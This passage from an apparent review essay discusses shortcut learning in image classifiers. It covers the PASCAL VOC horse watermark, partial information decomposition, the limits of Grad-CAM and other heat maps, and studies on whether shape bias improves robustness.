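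*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* describes both tests on the PASCAL VOC classifier. The classifier stopped recognising a horse when the mark was removed, and it labelled a sports car as a horse when the mark was added. These results are consistent with a classifier that uses only the mark, but the car stood on a green meadow, a likely place for a horse, so the mark may have worked only in combination with the grass.

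Images like these necessarily differ from the training data, so a network may fail on them because of the editing, as the artificial edges in shuffled images showed. If two networks agree on every unedited photograph, we can't tell from their accuracy that one uses the mark and the other the outline. They differ in how they would respond to edited pictures, or in how they work internally.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

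Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to describe such overlaps, called partial information decomposition. It divides the information that several sources give about a target into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, explain the idea with letters. Two letters with the same message give redundant information. If one letter is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is synergistic, because neither letter reveals the message alone. Unique information comes from only one source. For two cues A and B and a label Y, with I as mutual information, the parts must satisfy

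I(A, B; Y) = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

I(A; Y) = unique to A + redundant

I(B; Y) = unique to B + redundant

There are four unknown parts and only three equations. In extreme cases, there is still only one solution, as long as no part can be negative. For the horse and the mark, that solution is one redundant bit. If the label is instead the parity of two coin tosses, the solution is one synergistic bit.

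Other cases have many solutions. Suppose the label is "black cat", "white cat", "black dog" or "white dog", all equally common. The animal's colour gives one bit about the label, its shape gives one bit, and together they give two. If r bits are redundant, each cue has 1 − r unique bits, and the synergistic part is 2 − 2(1 − r) − r = r, so any r between 0 and 1 satisfies the equations.

Most people would probably choose 0, since colour and shape are independent. Williams and Beer's measure gives 1. For each value of the label, it takes the smallest amount of information that any one cue provides, and here each cue narrows four possibilities down to two. Critics objected that this treats equal amounts of information as the same information. But 0 is not obviously right either, because a black cat's colour and shape both rule out "white dog".

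Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and no consensus. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that no measure can have all three of these properties:

- No part is ever negative.
- Redundant information about a two-part label is the redundant information about the first part plus that about the second part once the first is known.
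- Renaming the possible values changes nothing.

Researchers also mean different things by redundancy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) distinguishes redundancy due to correlated sources, like the horse and its mark, from redundancy due to how the target depends on the sources.

*Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) applies the framework to images. It measures how misleading a dataset is by the unique information in its spurious features, such as the background. The main example is Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The background's unique information was larger than any information in the foreground. When the researchers reduced this unique information by mixing backgrounds, the networks' accuracy rose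 on the group of images where it was lowest.

The high value that Halder and colleagues found for the background is useful but strange. The label is the type of bird, and the bird is in the foreground, so a perfect reading of the foreground would leave the background with no unique information. They presumably got a high value because their program first compresses each image into one of a few clusters, which loses details of the bird. They measured the information that remains after this rather crude compression, which may well be a better guide to what a network learns first. But unique information in the data cannot show which cue a network uses. In the images of stars and moons, the network relied on location even though location had no unique information.

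### Testing the model instead of the data

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three terms to a trained model. It measures how much the model's error changes when some features of an image are replaced with those of randomly chosen images. A feature's unique part is the smallest reduction in error from keeping it in any context, where a context is the set of other features that are kept. The redundant part is the reduction from keeping only that feature, minus the unique part. The synergistic part is the largest reduction from keeping the feature in any context, minus the reduction from keeping it alone.

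This method can distinguish the four rules for the horse collection. The table gives the error rates for a horse photograph with a mark when the replacements come from random photographs in the same collection.

| Rule | Both replaced | Only outline kept | Only mark kept | Both kept | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | outline, unique |
| Mark only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | mark, unique |
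| Either cue is enough | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | redundant |
| Both cues necessary | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | synergistic |

For a photograph with neither a horse nor a mark, the last two results are swapped. A classifier that accepts either cue can rule out a horse only if both are missing, so the cues become synergistic. So the terms describe how a model uses its evidence for a particular image rather than a fixed property of the cues.

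The method works because replacing one cue creates images that the collection lacks, such as a horse without a mark. It still depends on unusual images, but it produces them automatically. Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on where the replacements come from.

They also show why a simpler summary can fail. Many methods give each pair of features a single score, positive for synergy and negative for redundancy. If the label is the parity of three features, some methods give every pair a score of 0 and miss the joint effect. Others give pairs scores of 1/4 or −1/4, although no pair has any effect of its own. The proof covers only this case, which matters here because parity is the extreme example of joint dependence.

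### What a heat map can hide

Researchers often use heat maps to look for shortcuts. These maps colour each part of an image by its importance to the network's answer. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains how to make them. A saliency map shows how strongly a category's score reacts to a small change in each pixel. Grad-CAM, a popular method, usually starts from the last convolutional layer. It weights each activation map by its effect on the score, adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. Users then enlarge the coarse result to fit the image.

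A map that is bright over a watermark shows that the decision was local only if each entry in the activation map depends on just the pixels beneath it. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) tested this by changing an image in small steps until a chosen entry fell towards zero, and recording which pixels had changed most. In ResNet-101, some entries depended on a bear's ear or head, while others depended on much of its body and the surroundings. In deep face-recognition networks, entries at the top of the map depended on the centre of the face.

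The evidence is a few example pictures, and the pixels that can most easily suppress an entry are not necessarily the ones that normally determine it. But the evidence agrees with Karjauv's finding that background positions can carry information about the object. A bright spot over a cat's ear may mean that the network used the ear, or that the entry there combines information from the whole cat.

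Vision transformers have the same problem. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many features, few of which are active at once. One feature, which they called "Despair", was most active at a patch of bare floor. They traced this activity to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature responded only if there was also a frowning face. They inspected 100 features in each layer by eye and found that misleading locations were rare in the early layers but reached about 14 percent in layer 22. Most features were therefore active roughly where their evidence was, but one can't identify the exceptions from the activity alone.

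Many heat maps also score each pixel or patch separately. Suppose a classifier accepts either the horse's outline or the mark. Covering only one of them changes nothing, so both look unimportant even though the answer depends entirely on them. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of pixels with a joint effect. Its program starts from an important pixel and adds others whose effect on the score changes most when that pixel changes. It prefers pixels from the same segment of the image, which makes the groups easier to interpret but makes the program less suited to finding a relation between distant parts, such as an ear and a tail.

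Aghilar and colleagues compared several kinds of heat map on 880 chest X-rays with boxes around the signs of disease. One test removes the regions that a map ranks highest and measures how fast the network's score falls, with lower numbers being better. Grad-CAM got 0.332, worse than the 0.309 of a random map, and the researchers' own method got 0.269. This test favours their method, which works by replacing regions. A second test checks whether the map's brightest point lies inside the box. A plain saliency map did best, with 43 percent, compared with 29 percent for their method and 27 percent for Grad-CAM. A map can therefore be better at finding the disease than at finding what the network depends on.

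A heat map can expose a shortcut in a single image, as it did with the horse watermark, but the model may still use a shortcut when the map shows none. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that this can happen because the image lacks the misleading feature. About four fifths of the PASCAL VOC horse images, for example, have no watermark. The study describes a method that groups the heat maps of many images by similarity, so that a cluster of maps with bright lower left corners stands out.

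### Does more shape bias make networks more robust?

If texture were mainly a shortcut, networks with a higher shape bias should cope better with changed conditions. Early results seemed to confirm this, because training on images in the style of paintings raised both shape bias and resistance to noise and blur. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects by also training networks on edge drawings, which have contours but hardly any texture.

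The experiments used a small ResNet and 20 ImageNet categories. After the first stage, every network in the table except the first continued training on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. The table shows each network's results on 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those results, and the average accuracy on corrupted photographs.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
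|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Photographs in painting styles | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Edge drawings in painting styles | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings, then photographs in painting styles | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Styled edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variety of style made the networks robust and that shape bias was mostly a by-product. The network trained on edge drawings used shape far more than the one trained on photographs but was slightly less robust, and the most robust network had only a moderate shape bias. They also say that edge drawings produced a stronger shape bias than painting styles, which is true of the number of shape answers but not of the usual ratio. Their main conclusion holds on either measure.

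*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among networks not trained against adversarial attacks, those with a higher shape bias tended to do moderately better on sketches, cartoons and other renditions, where the usual textures are missing. Adversarially trained networks did best on such images when they balanced shape and texture.

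Networks with some ability to use very fine detail tended to do better on every type of test except adversarial attacks. Even the best network recognised only 9 percent of images from fine detail alone, and Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that datasets may share shortcuts based on such detail. Still, the result does not support the idea that fine detail is generally unreliable.

*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that as shape bias rose, networks usually became more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise. This shows that a preference for shape over texture is a poor measure of whether a network avoids shortcuts, but not that global shape is useless.

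### The case for "local shortcut" as a working category

The term is still useful for something like a watermark. An experimenter can erase the mark or paste it into another picture while leaving the rest of the image almost unchanged, which provides both missing rows in the horse table. Even without a general theory of local and global, the experimenter can specify the region and show that the answer depends on whether the mark is there.

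Local shortcuts may also affect a network's layers differently from shortcuts spread over the whole image. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes networks trained on chest X-rays with artificial shortcuts that always matched the diagnosis. When the shortcut was noise spread over the image, predictions from the earliest layers were already far too confident. With small localised marks, strong overconfidence appeared only in later layers. The researchers attribute this difference to the noise having simpler features. The noise covers the whole image, but a filter a few pixels wide may be enough to detect it, so "diffuse" describes it better than "global".

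Natural shortcuts are harder to classify. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses heat maps to test whether a shortcut occupies a fixed region. In one set of chest X-rays the shortcuts looked diffuse, but the researchers say they cannot be certain, partly because the disease does not always appear in the same place.

The separation is hardest when the local evidence is part of the object, unlike a watermark in the corner of a horse photo, which can be erased without changing the horse. Covering a cat's eye also changes the arrangement of its face, so a drop in accuracy may come from the missing eye or from the altered arrangement. Swapping in a dog's eye has the same problem. If Wertheimer was right that each part depends on the whole, no edit could change the eye without changing something else about the face.
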